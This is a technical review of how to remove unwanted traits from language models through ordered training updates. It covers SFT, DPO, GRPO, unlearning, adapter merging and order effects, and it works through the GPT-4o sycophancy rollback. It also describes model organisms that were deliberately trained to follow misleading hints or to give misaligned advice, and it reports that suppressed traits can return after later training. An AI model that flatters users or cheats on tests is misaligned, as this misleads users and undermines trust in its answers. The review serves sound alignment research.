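# Designing sequences of model updates that remove an unwanted trait

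## What it means to remove a trait by a sequence of updates

Developers usually train a large language model in several stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then train it further to shape how it answers, and they keep changing it after release. Any of these stages can leave behind a tendency they don't want, such as flattery, cheating on tests or harmful advice. Such a tendency is a trait, and its rate is the share of responses to a fixed set of prompts that show it. An update is one training stage, with its own data, objective and length, that turns one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) into the next. Removing a trait by a sequence of updates means choosing several stages and their order so that the trait's rate falls while the model keeps its abilities and picks up no other bad behaviour.

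### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more eager to please, a trait usually called sycophancy. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

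The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy. In its posts, the company reports no experiment that tests the changes separately, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

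Before release, scores on standard evaluation sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later described as wrong.

Rolling back the update worked because OpenAI still had a recent version with more balanced behaviour. It also meant giving up whatever else the update had improved. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed changes to training and system prompts against sycophancy as future work. Removing a trait while keeping what else the model learned from the update is harder than undoing the update, and it takes more training.

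### The updates a designer can choose from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Given N prompts x_i with target responses y_i, it minimises

−(1/N) Σ log P(y_i | x_i, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. To remove sycophancy, a designer might pair prompts that invite flattery with candid answers.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each item consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a less preferred response y⁻, and the loss on it is

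−log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model's preference for y⁺ over y⁻ grows relative to the frozen copy's. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, that DPO is simpler because it needs no separate reward model.

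Reinforcement learning (RL) scores responses that the model writes itself and trains the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL, samples several responses to one prompt and compares their rewards. If response i earns reward r_i, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation s, its advantage is (r_i − μ)/s. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO against cheating on multiple-choice questions. It sampled four responses per question and gave +1 for the true answer and −1 for a wrong answer that a hint in the prompt had suggested. If all four responses earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal.

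The main practical difference between these methods is whose responses the model learns from, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them on that basis. SFT and the usual form of DPO use responses from outside the model, so they can introduce behaviour that it would hardly ever produce unaided. RL uses the model's own responses, so it corrects mistakes the model actually makes, but it can ordinarily reinforce good behaviour only if some appears in the samples.

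Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or behaviour. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses SFT by raising the loss on unwanted examples. This objective doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, and the damage can be severe. He and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that they had trained to follow wrong hints. The model switched to the hint's answer on 71.9% of the questions it got right without a hint. Gradient ascent cut this flip rate to 0.6%, the lowest in their comparison. But accuracy on the hinted questions also fell, from 9.7% to 0.7%, even though the researchers had mixed in ordinary training on hint-free examples to protect normal answering. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the same method was less damaging but also less effective, leaving the flip rate at 44.7%.

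Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of building an update that works with different training objectives. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + sBA, where s is a scaling constant. Because B and A are thin, they have far fewer numbers to train than W. Together they form an adapter, which a designer can use with SFT or RL, or for unlearning. For example, *LUNE* (2025) trains adapters on false answers, such as a wrong capital for France, to make a model lose a fact.

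Developers typically merge an adapter into W and store the sum in the number format of the released model, and rounding can then erase small changes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) reports that, on a 120-billion-parameter model, merging kept 34% of the update's size in a 16-bit format and 7% in a lower-precision release. A standard adapter lost most of its gain on coding benchmarks once merged. This evidence concerns task performance, but rounding does not depend on an update's purpose. The problem matters more in a sequence than in a single update, because a designer who measures a trait with the adapter attached and then starts the next update from the merged weights is training a different model from the one measured.

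### The problem stated formally

Let D specify an update: its data, objective and length. Training then acts as a map U_D from weights to weights. Writing U_k for the map of the k-th update and θ_0 for the starting checkpoint, a sequence of K updates produces

θ_K = U_K( … U_2(U_1(θ_0)) … ).

The order is part of the choice, since U_2(U_1(θ_0)) and U_1(U_2(θ_0)) are in general different models. Let r(θ) be the rate of the trait, a_j(θ) the score on ability test j, and o_i(θ) the rate of off-target trait i, meaning a behaviour that no update was supposed to change. The designer wants to

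minimise r(θ_K), subject to

a_j(θ_K) ≥ a_j(θ_0) − ε_j for every ability j,

o_i(θ_K) ≤ o_i(θ_0) + δ_i for every off-target trait i,

r(U_L(θ_K)) ≤ ρ for every later training run L in a chosen set.

ε_j, δ_i and ρ are tolerances that someone has to choose. Training is random because the order of the data and the sampled responses vary, so each quantity should be defined as an average over repeated runs.

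He and colleagues come close to this statement. They measure how far the behaviour falls immediately, how well that reduction survives further training, and how much general ability remains, but they set no separate criterion for off-target traits. The GPT-4o episode is a fair argument for adding one, because the failure was in a behaviour that the release tests did not track, and a constraint has no effect if nobody measures the quantity it limits.

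Removal here means a fall in r(θ), which doesn't measure what happens inside the model, so whatever produced the trait may survive. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those rules. The share of deleted rules in the models' output dropped quickly from about one half to near zero. The internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps, and when a deleted rule appeared in context, the models could still predict what should follow. The time to suppress the output grew with the inverse of the learning rate, whereas the time to lose the representations grew with its inverse square. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour therefore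 takes about ten times longer to disappear and the representations about a hundred times longer. The results were similar for models trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

A grammar rule is very different from a trait like flattery, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes earlier work that found a similar result for toxic language. After DPO, the weight vectors that promote toxic text largely remained, and small changes spread through the model steered its activations around them. The limit on how much the trait returns therefore has to be a separate condition. He et al. reduced the rate of harmful answers in one model to 3.8% with SFT and 3.2% with GRPO. After further training on the data that had caused the trait, the rates were 14.8% and 6.3%, respectively.

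### What a sequence has to beat

A sequence requires several training runs, plus the failed attempts made while designing it. Simpler remedies exist, and a designer should have a reason for rejecting each one.

**Going back to an earlier checkpoint** takes the least work. It suited OpenAI's case because the trait had arrived with the latest update and the company had kept the previous version. But the model loses everything it has learned since that checkpoint. If the trait dates from pretraining, as toxic language often does, there may be no useful earlier checkpoint. A team that builds on another group's open-weight model may have only the final checkpoint.

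Researchers judge unlearning against retraining without the offending data, though *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes such retraining as computationally prohibitive for modern language models. The result also depends on which examples are left out. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) writes A(D) for the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D (here the whole training set). Retraining without a given set S of unwanted examples yields A(D∖S), which the paper calls untraining. It reserves the word unlearning for removing the whole behaviour, which requires A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every example of that behaviour in D. The two models can differ greatly. If S contains ordinary examples that the model could have predicted from the rest of its data, retraining without S changes almost nothing, because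 the model learns the same behaviour from the examples that remain.

So the designer needs S_full, but for a behaviour it may be impossible to list. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a request to stop reproducing one song is difficult, because the requester may not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token collection support the output. With GPT-4o, the suspected cause was the balance between reward signals, which is not an entry one can delete from a list of documents. Gradient ascent does not offer a general shortcut to the retrained model either. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proved for simple linear models that the result of gradient ascent depends on the order of the earlier training stages, and found the same dependence in language models.

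**One stage on mixed data** puts the corrective examples, the ability data and the safety data into a single run. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, it minimises the summed loss over all tasks t,

Σ_t E_{(x,y)∼D_t} [ L(f_θ(x), y) ],

where f_θ is the model, D_t is the data for task t and L is the loss. There is no order to get wrong, and the old tasks stay in view throughout. But the designer must still have the old data, or be able to generate a substitute for it. Chen and colleagues list storage and privacy as the costs of keeping the originals. The designer must also choose how much weight each part gets, and the GPT-4o update is a warning that changes which look good one at a time can combine badly. A mixed stage is also a poor fit when the data for one step have to come from the model that an earlier step produced. Where none of these obstacles applies, mixing is the natural default,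 and a sequence ought to beat it at equal training cost before anyone prefers the sequence.

### Model organisms

To compare remedies, researchers need a model whose trait they understand. Commercial models seldom offer that, so researchers often build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a known bad trait. He and colleagues made two kinds. They trained the first on 2,000 worked answers to multiple-choice questions. In 80% of these, the prompt contained a cue naming a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given that answer, and the target response chose that option. In GPT-OSS-20B, this training raised the share of right answers that flipped to the cued wrong option from 26.1% to 70.3%. They fine-tuned the second on insecure computer code, following earlier work in which such training had also affected a model's behavior in unrelated conversations.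 The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended test prompts. For example, it might suggest expired medication to a user who was bored.

The two model organisms need different data. The researchers could write 1,000 examples to correct the cheating, using the same kinds of cue with honest reasoning. The insecure-code model has no cue to target, so they had to use general safety data. In both cases they knew the trait's cause and starting rate, and could repeat the experiment from the same checkpoint.

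The researchers also had the clean model from before the trait was added. They could have solved the problem by going back to it, and the experiment is informative only because they did not. A designer facing a real trait may have no such copy. We also don't know how closely a tendency added by a short fine-tuning run resembles one that built up over the whole of training. The cheating organism is somewhat reassuring on this point, since the original model already followed the hint about a quarter of the time, and SFT brought the organism's rate well below that, to 5.9%.

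### Removing a behaviour and removing a fact

Much of the evidence on removal comes from experiments with facts, such as details of fictional authors, passages from books and hazardous biology. A fact has fairly clear boundaries, so one can test for it by asking in several ways, but someone has to decide what an unwanted behaviour includes. *Position* (2026), an essay on overuse of the term "machine unlearning", gives the example of help with making bombs, where the model could refuse only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. This is a policy choice that the training data cannot settle, and two developers could reasonably choose differently.

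Methods for removing knowledge do not transfer cleanly to traits either. Atil and colleagues first tried an objective designed to remove dangerous knowledge, which pushes a model's internal activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction while holding them steady on other text. Applied to toxic language, it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained classifiers to find the directions that mark toxic text at several depths of the network, and penalised activations along those directions. This reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

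With facts, too, the measured rate may fall while the model retains the knowledge. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge without removing it, but adds that suppression may be enough in many deployments. Experiments on facts are therefore useful for learning how one update disturbs the effects of another, but they are weak evidence about how far a given method will lower a trait.

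## Why the order of two updates changes the result

Each update changes the weights that the next one starts from. If a designer trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, the gradients for B are computed on a model that A has already changed. Reversing the order uses the same data and the same number of steps but ends at different weights. For very short updates, calculus gives the size and direction of the difference. For longer ones there are only experiments, and nearly all of them measure loss or task accuracy. The only evidence on traits is one test of how safely a model replies and two test questions on sycophancy.

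### One gradient step on each dataset

Let L_A(θ) be the loss on dataset A at weights θ. Its gradient g_A lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and its Hessian H_A is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. L_B, g_B and H_B are defined the same way for dataset B. A step of plain gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate. When written without an argument, g and H are evaluated at the starting checkpoint θ_0.

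One step on A followed by one step on B leads to

θ_AB = θ_0 − η g_A − η g_B(θ_0 − η g_A).

The last gradient belongs to the point that A's step has reached. Expanding it around θ_0 gives g_B − η H_B g_A, plus terms of order η², so

θ_AB = θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + O(η³).

Exchanging the letters gives the opposite order:

θ_BA = θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + O(η³).

Both orders share the movement −η(g_A + g_B), which cancels when we subtract:

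θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

The vector b = H_B g_A − H_A g_B is called the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. It measures the difference between how A's step changes B's gradient and how B's step changes A's. With k steps on each dataset, the leading term of the order gap grows like k²η², while the movement common to both orders grows like kη. Taking twenty steps on each instead of one multiplies the order gap by about 400 and the distance travelled by about 20, as long as the gradients and Hessians stay roughly constant.

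To say which order is better, the designer needs a target loss L_E, something that should be low at the end. Because the two endpoints are close together, the difference in target loss is the target's gradient times the displacement between them:

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) = η² g_E · b + O(η³).

If the dot product g_E · b is negative, A should go first, and if it is positive, B should. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, proposed this product as a test of whether a training schedule could be improved. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used it to predict, before training in either order, which order would be better. Sweeney also used it to rank many datasets, which is discussed with the search methods below.

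The same calculation applies to an ability the designer wants to protect, with L_E as the loss on that ability. Each ability test and each off-target trait has its own dot product, and the signs of these dot products may differ.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. Its two updates use the losses L_A = ½(x − 1)² and L_B = ½(x + y − 1)², with a learning rate η of 0.1.

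When A comes first, its gradient is (−1, 0) and the model moves to (0.1, 0). B's gradient there is (−0.9, −0.9), so the model ends at (0.19, 0.09). When B comes first, the model moves to (0.1, 0.1), where A's gradient is (−0.9, 0), and ends at (0.19, 0.10). The first endpoint minus the second is (0, −0.01). The formula gives the same difference, since H_B g_A is (−1, −1) and H_A g_B is (−1, 0), so b is (0, −1) and η²b is (0, −0.01). The match is exact because the third derivatives of quadratic losses are zero.

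Now let the target loss be ½(y − 1)². Its gradient at the start is (0, −1), and the dot product with b is +1, so B should go first. The actual losses are 0.414 for A then B and 0.405 for B then A. The predicted gap was 0.0100, and the actual gap is 0.0091. Most of the error comes from evaluating the target's gradient at the start, even though both orders move away from that point together. Evaluating it at the shared point (0.2, 0.1) changes the prediction to 0.0090, and Sweeney uses this correction by default for pairs.

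Changing the target can reverse which update should go first. For ½(y + 1)², A should go first, because the loss is then 0.594, compared with 0.605 if B goes first. Going last also doesn't always give an update the lowest loss on its own data. In this example, B's own loss is 0.252 when B goes first and 0.259 when it goes last.

The designer could also take one step on the sum L_A + L_B, which ends at (0.20, 0.10), the shared movement −η(g_A + g_B). So a mixture and a sequence also differ only at second order, by (−0.01, −0.01) for A then B and (−0.01, 0) for B then A.

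### How well the forecast works on language models

Sweeney tested the rule on triples, each made of two training datasets and a target. The datasets in the 480 SFT triples were task categories from Dolly, a collection of instructions with example answers. Those in the 356 DPO triples were subsets of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference comparisons. For each triple, Sweeney trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in both orders with the same batches and measured the target loss on held-out data. Sweeney then checked whether the forecast had picked the better order, which guessing would do half the time.

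Another 1,020 trials used Llama-3.2-1B and ordinary next-word training on text from different domains, such as legal documents and computer code. In every case, Sweeney computed the forecast only once, at the starting checkpoint, however long the training ran. The table gives the share of correct forecasts by the number of training steps on each dataset.

| Training | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
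|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.1% | – | – | 73.1% | – |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.9% | – | – | 72.2% | – |
| Text domains, Llama-3.2-1B | 93.0% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| The same with the AdamW optimiser | – | 47.7% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 46.7% |

The decline with length is expected from the derivation, since the bracket describes only the neighbourhood of the starting checkpoint. A forecast that is right 73% of the time can still be useful if its mistakes occur where the order hardly matters. At 20 steps, following the forecast removed 58% of the avoidable loss for SFT and 55% for DPO, compared with choosing the order at random. In the Llama trials at 50 steps, it also removed 55%.

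The second derivatives seem to be necessary. A simpler rule, which trains last on whichever dataset has the gradient more similar to the target's, was right on 77.5% of 204 Llama triples, against 93.6% for the bracket. The extra computation is modest because the bracket needs only two Hessian-vector products, not a whole Hessian, and each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. On Llama-3.2-1B, the forecast took 0.8 seconds, while training in both orders with 20 steps on each dataset took 10.8 seconds.

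These experiments are narrower than a real removal sequence in two ways. Sweeney trained only two weight matrices in the model's last layer, roughly 1–2% of its parameters, although a version with eight layers of Llama still reached 80.9%. Sweeney also paired SFT only with SFT and DPO only with DPO, so the experiments don't show whether an SFT update should precede a DPO update, which a designer would often want to know.

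### What the forecast leaves out

A trait's rate is a count, so it has no gradient. The designer has to use a loss instead, such as the loss on candid replies to prompts that invite flattery, and the trait's rate may not change along with that loss. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, moved three models a small fixed distance along the gradients of five tasks. The loss responded smoothly in all fifteen cases. Accuracy, which is a share of responses like a trait's rate, changed by about two percentage points or less in thirteen of them, but one model gained ten points on a question-answering task from the same small move. An order that is slightly better by loss could therefore leave the trait's rate unchanged or shift it a good deal.

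The effect can also be too small to matter. The average difference in target loss between Sweeney's two orders ranged from about 0.00001 to 0.48, depending on the model and learning rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at the lowest learning rate tested, the difference averaged 0.0001 and the forecast was right only 56% of the time.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured how soon order starts to matter. They expressed the distance between the two endpoints as a fraction of the distance travelled. To leading order this fraction is ηκ, where

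κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖.

In the worked example κ is 0.45, so at a step size of 0.1 the endpoints differ by about 5% of the distance travelled. In seven language models with LoRA adapters, the step size at which this difference reached 10% varied by three orders of magnitude. Within a single model, κ differed by up to 15 times between pairs of tasks. In three models that were also trained on all their weights, κ was typically about four times larger than with adapters, and in one case 60 times. So a designer can't assume that a step size that is safe for one pair of updates is safe for another. Reordering may also change the result less in a sequence of adapters than in a sequence of full fine-tuning runs.

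The more serious doubt is whether the bracket's predictions hold on new data. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed the bracket from the same batches as the updates, it matched the measured difference almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. They then preregistered a harder test on four other models, using one sample of data to compute the bracket, a second to compute the updates and a third to measure the effects. The cosine between the predicted and actual displacement, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.9987 with shared data to a median of 0.043. Predicting no effect would have been more accurate. The test was formally invalid because only 47 of 120 task pairs met its rule on step sizes, but the predictions also failed on those 47.

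In a pilot of Sweeney's one-step DPO experiment, the predicted and actual displacements had a mean cosine of 0.999. This is so close to the shared-data figure that the bracket and the updates probably used the same training batches, even though the target loss came from held-out data. If they did, the 98–99% result mostly confirms the algebra, and a designer who estimates the bracket on a small sample before a long run should expect a lower figure. How much lower is unclear, because the failed test estimated each bracket from only 60 examples per task, and larger samples would reduce the noise.

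There is, however, some evidence that at least part of the bracket is stable across samples. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) used the bracket to score each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary by how much it contributes to the loss gap between the two orders. Brackets from separate batches agreed on most of the 20 highest-scoring fragments, whereas random directions of the same length shared only 35–49% of them. Sweeney also used the bracket to identify which of two models had come from which order, after each had taken one step on both datasets. This worked in 92% of cases across four language models, though the trace that the order left in the weights faded with further training. Agreement about the most affected words is still a weaker result than predicting which order lowers a target loss.

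The optimiser can also make the order of updates matter. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, but most language-model training uses AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko note that such memory can produce an order effect proportional to η, which for small steps is much larger than one proportional to η². Momentum, a simple form of memory, shows why. At each step, the optimiser replaces a stored vector v with γv + g, where g is the current gradient, and moves the weights by −ηv. After one step on each dataset, the first dataset's gradient has counted 1 + γ times and the second's once. Even without curvature, the result of training on A first therefore differs from that of training on B first by −ηγ(g_A − g_B).

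With γ = 0.9, the worked example ends at (0.28, 0.09) for A then B and at (0.28, 0.19) for B then A. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.10, and the optimiser's memory accounts for 0.09 of it. This may partly explain why Sweeney's forecasts stayed within eight points of guessing under AdamW. As a precaution, every update can start with an empty optimiser, so that A's gradients cannot carry over into B's steps and the extra term disappears. A learning rate that falls over the whole sequence causes a similar first-order effect, because whichever dataset comes first gets the larger steps. Restarting the schedule for each update avoids this.

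### Order effects in longer training

Real updates run for hundreds of steps or more, and their order can then make a large difference. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a capability task and a safety task, in both orders. The model is now several generations old, but the experiment tests the effect of order unusually directly. The capability tasks were ARC (school science questions), CQA and CQA2 (both commonsense questions). The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), and replying gracefully after someone points out an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). Each dataset had 2,261 examples, each stage ran for 100 steps, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

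Forgetting here means the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the second. In all nine pairs of tasks, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. The average drop was 17.9 points when the first task was a safety task and 3.8 when it was a capability task. The final accuracies for four of the pairs show the outcomes a designer would choose between.

| Tasks | Capability first: capability / safety | Safety first: capability / safety |
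|---|---|---|
| ARC and BBQ | 76.2% / 97.7% | 77.6% / 54.6% |
| CQA and BBQ | 53.4% / 97.8% | 71.3% / 51.2% |
| CQA2 and ToxiGen | 51.8% / 91.0% | 60.6% / 53.1% |
| ARC and SaFeRDialogues | 76.8% / 98.1% | 76.0% / 94.3% |

For ARC and BBQ the choice is easy, because putting safety last lowers science accuracy by 1.4 points and improves the stereotype score by 43. For CQA and BBQ, the model does well on whichever task comes last and worse on the other, so reordering alone doesn't solve the problem. SaFeRDialogues is the closest of the three safety tasks to a trait in this report's sense, because a classifier scored replies that the model wrote itself. Its scores dropped by only 0.8 to 4.4 points. ToxiGen and BBQ used a fixed question-and-answer format, and some of their losses may come more from interference between answer formats than from a change in how the model would treat people.

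The loss of accuracy was also uneven across groups. When any of the three capability tasks followed ToxiGen, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims. In the worst case, one group's accuracy fell ten points more than the average. A designer who measures only the overall rate after reordering the updates could miss such a drop.

Ung and colleagues looked for the cause in the curvature of the loss. Suppose training on A has brought the model close to a minimum of L_A, so that g_A is almost zero, and training on B then moves the weights by Δ. The loss on A rises by about

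½ Δᵀ H_A Δ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δ‖²,

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of H_A and measures how steeply the loss curves upwards in its sharpest direction. ToxiGen and BBQ ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues did not. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. That is a correlation over a handful of tasks, but the inequality suggests two things to try: put the update with the sharpest minimum last, or keep the following update short and its learning rate low. Raising the learning rate of the second task did increase forgetting in their runs. It would be natural to put a removal last for the same reason, though a developer who releases open weights has no control over what others train afterwards.

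Evidence of an order effect on sycophancy is much weaker. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) varied the constant β in the DPO loss while training Mistral-7B. Pollanen trained one copy of the model for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 steps at β = 0.01. Pollanen then compared the two resulting models using a score that is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

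| Test | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the model's final state depends on its path as well as on the final setting. But the longer path had twice as many steps, so the extra training could have caused the damage by itself. Either training for 400 steps at 0.01 or swapping the two settings in the path would have separated these explanations. The sycophancy result is not statistically significant. It is based on two questions about false claims, and the scores on those questions tended to move in opposite directions as β changed. I would not base a choice of order on this experiment, although it is reasonable to warn that returning a setting to its old value does not return the model to its old state.

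### Training in stages or on a mixture

Mixing the datasets avoids the choice of order, and Rukhovich and colleagues worked out how it affects the target loss in the limit of many small steps. Relative to an even mixture, training on A then B and training on B then A change the target loss by equal and opposite amounts, to leading order. So unless the two orders give the same loss, one does better than the mixture and the other does worse. In the worked example, two steps on the average of L_A and L_B give a target loss of 0.412, between the 0.414 and 0.405 of the two sequences.

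Choosing an order at random therefore gains nothing on average over the mixture, so staging the updates helps only with some knowledge of which order is better. This result applies to a single target. When there is a trait to lower and several abilities to keep, the order that does better on one measure may do worse on another, and the mixture is then a compromise that neither order provides.

Rukhovich and colleagues tested the theory on a small GPT-2 model that was learning English and Russian. They took four checkpoints from a run with equal amounts of both languages and trained each for 4,000 steps with extra English and 4,000 with extra Russian, in both orders. This kept the total amount of each language the same as in the even mixture. The model was generally better at the language it had seen more of in the last 4,000 steps, and worse at the other. The losses were around 3 and the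 changes were between 0.004 and 0.035. The bracket predicted the direction correctly at three of the four checkpoints, even though the derivation does not apply to Adam, the optimizer they used. Four checkpoints are too few to say much about its reliability.

The theory assumes that each dataset has a fixed loss function, so it doesn't settle the most familiar two-stage sequence, SFT followed by preference training. The DPO loss includes a frozen copy of the model, usually the checkpoint that SFT has just produced. The SFT update therefore changes the DPO update's objective as well as its starting point, and a different term replaces H_B g_A in the bracket. RL depends even more on the earlier update, because the current model also generates the training responses. Training on a mixture of SFT and RL data is therefore a different experiment from running the two stages in either order, and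 comparing them requires training a model each way.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, followed a model through four training stages: mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks and instruction following. Search training raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 22.0% to 45.2%. Shopping training then cut it to 14.6%, and instruction training, which included no search, raised it to 33.5%. Mathematics fell from 25.8% to 6.0% and recovered only to 10.2%. These swings are far larger than any in the one-step experiments. The partial recovery of search also suggests that shopping training had suppressed much of the skill without erasing it. If the suppressed behaviour were an unwanted trait, later training could bring it back. Wang and colleagues tested only one order, reasoning that developers usually arrange stages by what each requires, so the experiment doesn't show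 whether another order would have caused less forgetting.

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) compares different orders of training stages for a coding skill, both with each other and with training on all the stages at once. It started from a version of Qwen3-4B that repaired 9.6% of 500 real software faults. RL on whole repair attempts ran throughout. A frozen copy of the model, given part of the correct repair, supplied extra guidance, first on finding the faulty code, then on reproducing the failure, and finally on writing the fix. Training in that order raised the success rate to 16.4%. Giving all three kinds of guidance at once reached 12.4%, and the reverse order reached 11.4%. A third order, which began with reproducing the failure but still ended with writing the fix, reached 12.6%, so putting the fix last was not enough to get the full improvement.

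There were no repeat runs with other random seeds, and with 500 test cases, chance alone gives each of these differences a standard error of about two points. The gap between the staged run and the mixture is therefore suggestive at best. The proposed explanation is that the extra guidance applies to the model's own attempts, so advice about the fix is of little use until the model can find the code that needs fixing.

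## Sequences in which an early step makes a later one work

An update can fail because it comes too soon. If a model shows the trait in every sample, RL has no good behaviour to reinforce, so the model may need a short stage of SFT first. Other updates need an earlier one to produce their training data or a model worth copying. The evidence on cheating, harmful advice and repetitive text is about behaviours, whereas the evidence on distillation is about abilities and knowledge, and some of the evidence on SFT before RL comes from mathematics.

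### When RL has nothing to compare

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. In the cheating experiment of He and colleagues, a model that follows the hint in all four samples gets a reward of −1 for each, so it learns nothing from that prompt.

If one of the four samples gives the true answer instead, the rewards are (+1, −1, −1, −1), with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The honest response then has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so one honest response is enough for training to make that response more likely and the others less likely.

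Suppose the model gives a good response with probability p, independently each time. A group of n samples then contains both kinds with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With four samples, this is 4% when p is 0.01, 34% when p is 0.1 and 88% when p is 0.5. A short SFT stage can raise p from near zero. The formula is symmetrical, so the signal also weakens as p approaches 1, so a first stage that works very well leaves RL little to learn from.

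The table gives the results for both cheating models. Accuracy is measured on questions without a hint, and the flip rate is the share of correct answers that change when a hint is added. PEARL is the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B flip rate | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.8% | 19.8% | 57.5% | 26.1% |
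| Trained to cheat | 46.8% | 71.9% | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| … then SFT | 47.4% | 3.9% | 57.2% | 5.9% |
| … then GRPO | 25.1% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| … then SFT and GRPO | 40.8% | 1.3% | 56.0% | 7.2% |
| … then PEARL | 49.7% | 1.6% | 58.7% | 2.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed completely on its own but worked after one pass of SFT. Compared with SFT alone, the two stages together lowered the flip rate by 2.6 points but also lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, so a designer could reasonably decide that the RL stage wasn't worth adding. On the larger model, GRPO worked on its own, and adding the SFT stage made no clear difference.

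He and colleagues attribute the failure on Qwen3-4B to the lack of contrast between samples. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a complete lack of signal would have left the model unchanged, and its accuracy without hints fell by almost half. The reward of −0.2 that GRPO gave to wrong answers not named by the hint may also have contributed. If three samples follow the hint and the fourth picks some other wrong option, the rewards are (−0.2, −1, −1, −1), and the fourth again has an advantage of +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives an arbitrary wrong answer the same advantage that the right one would get. PEARL leaves such responses out of the comparison for this reason. But this flaw explains the lost accuracy better than the continued cheating, and no experiment separated the two causes.

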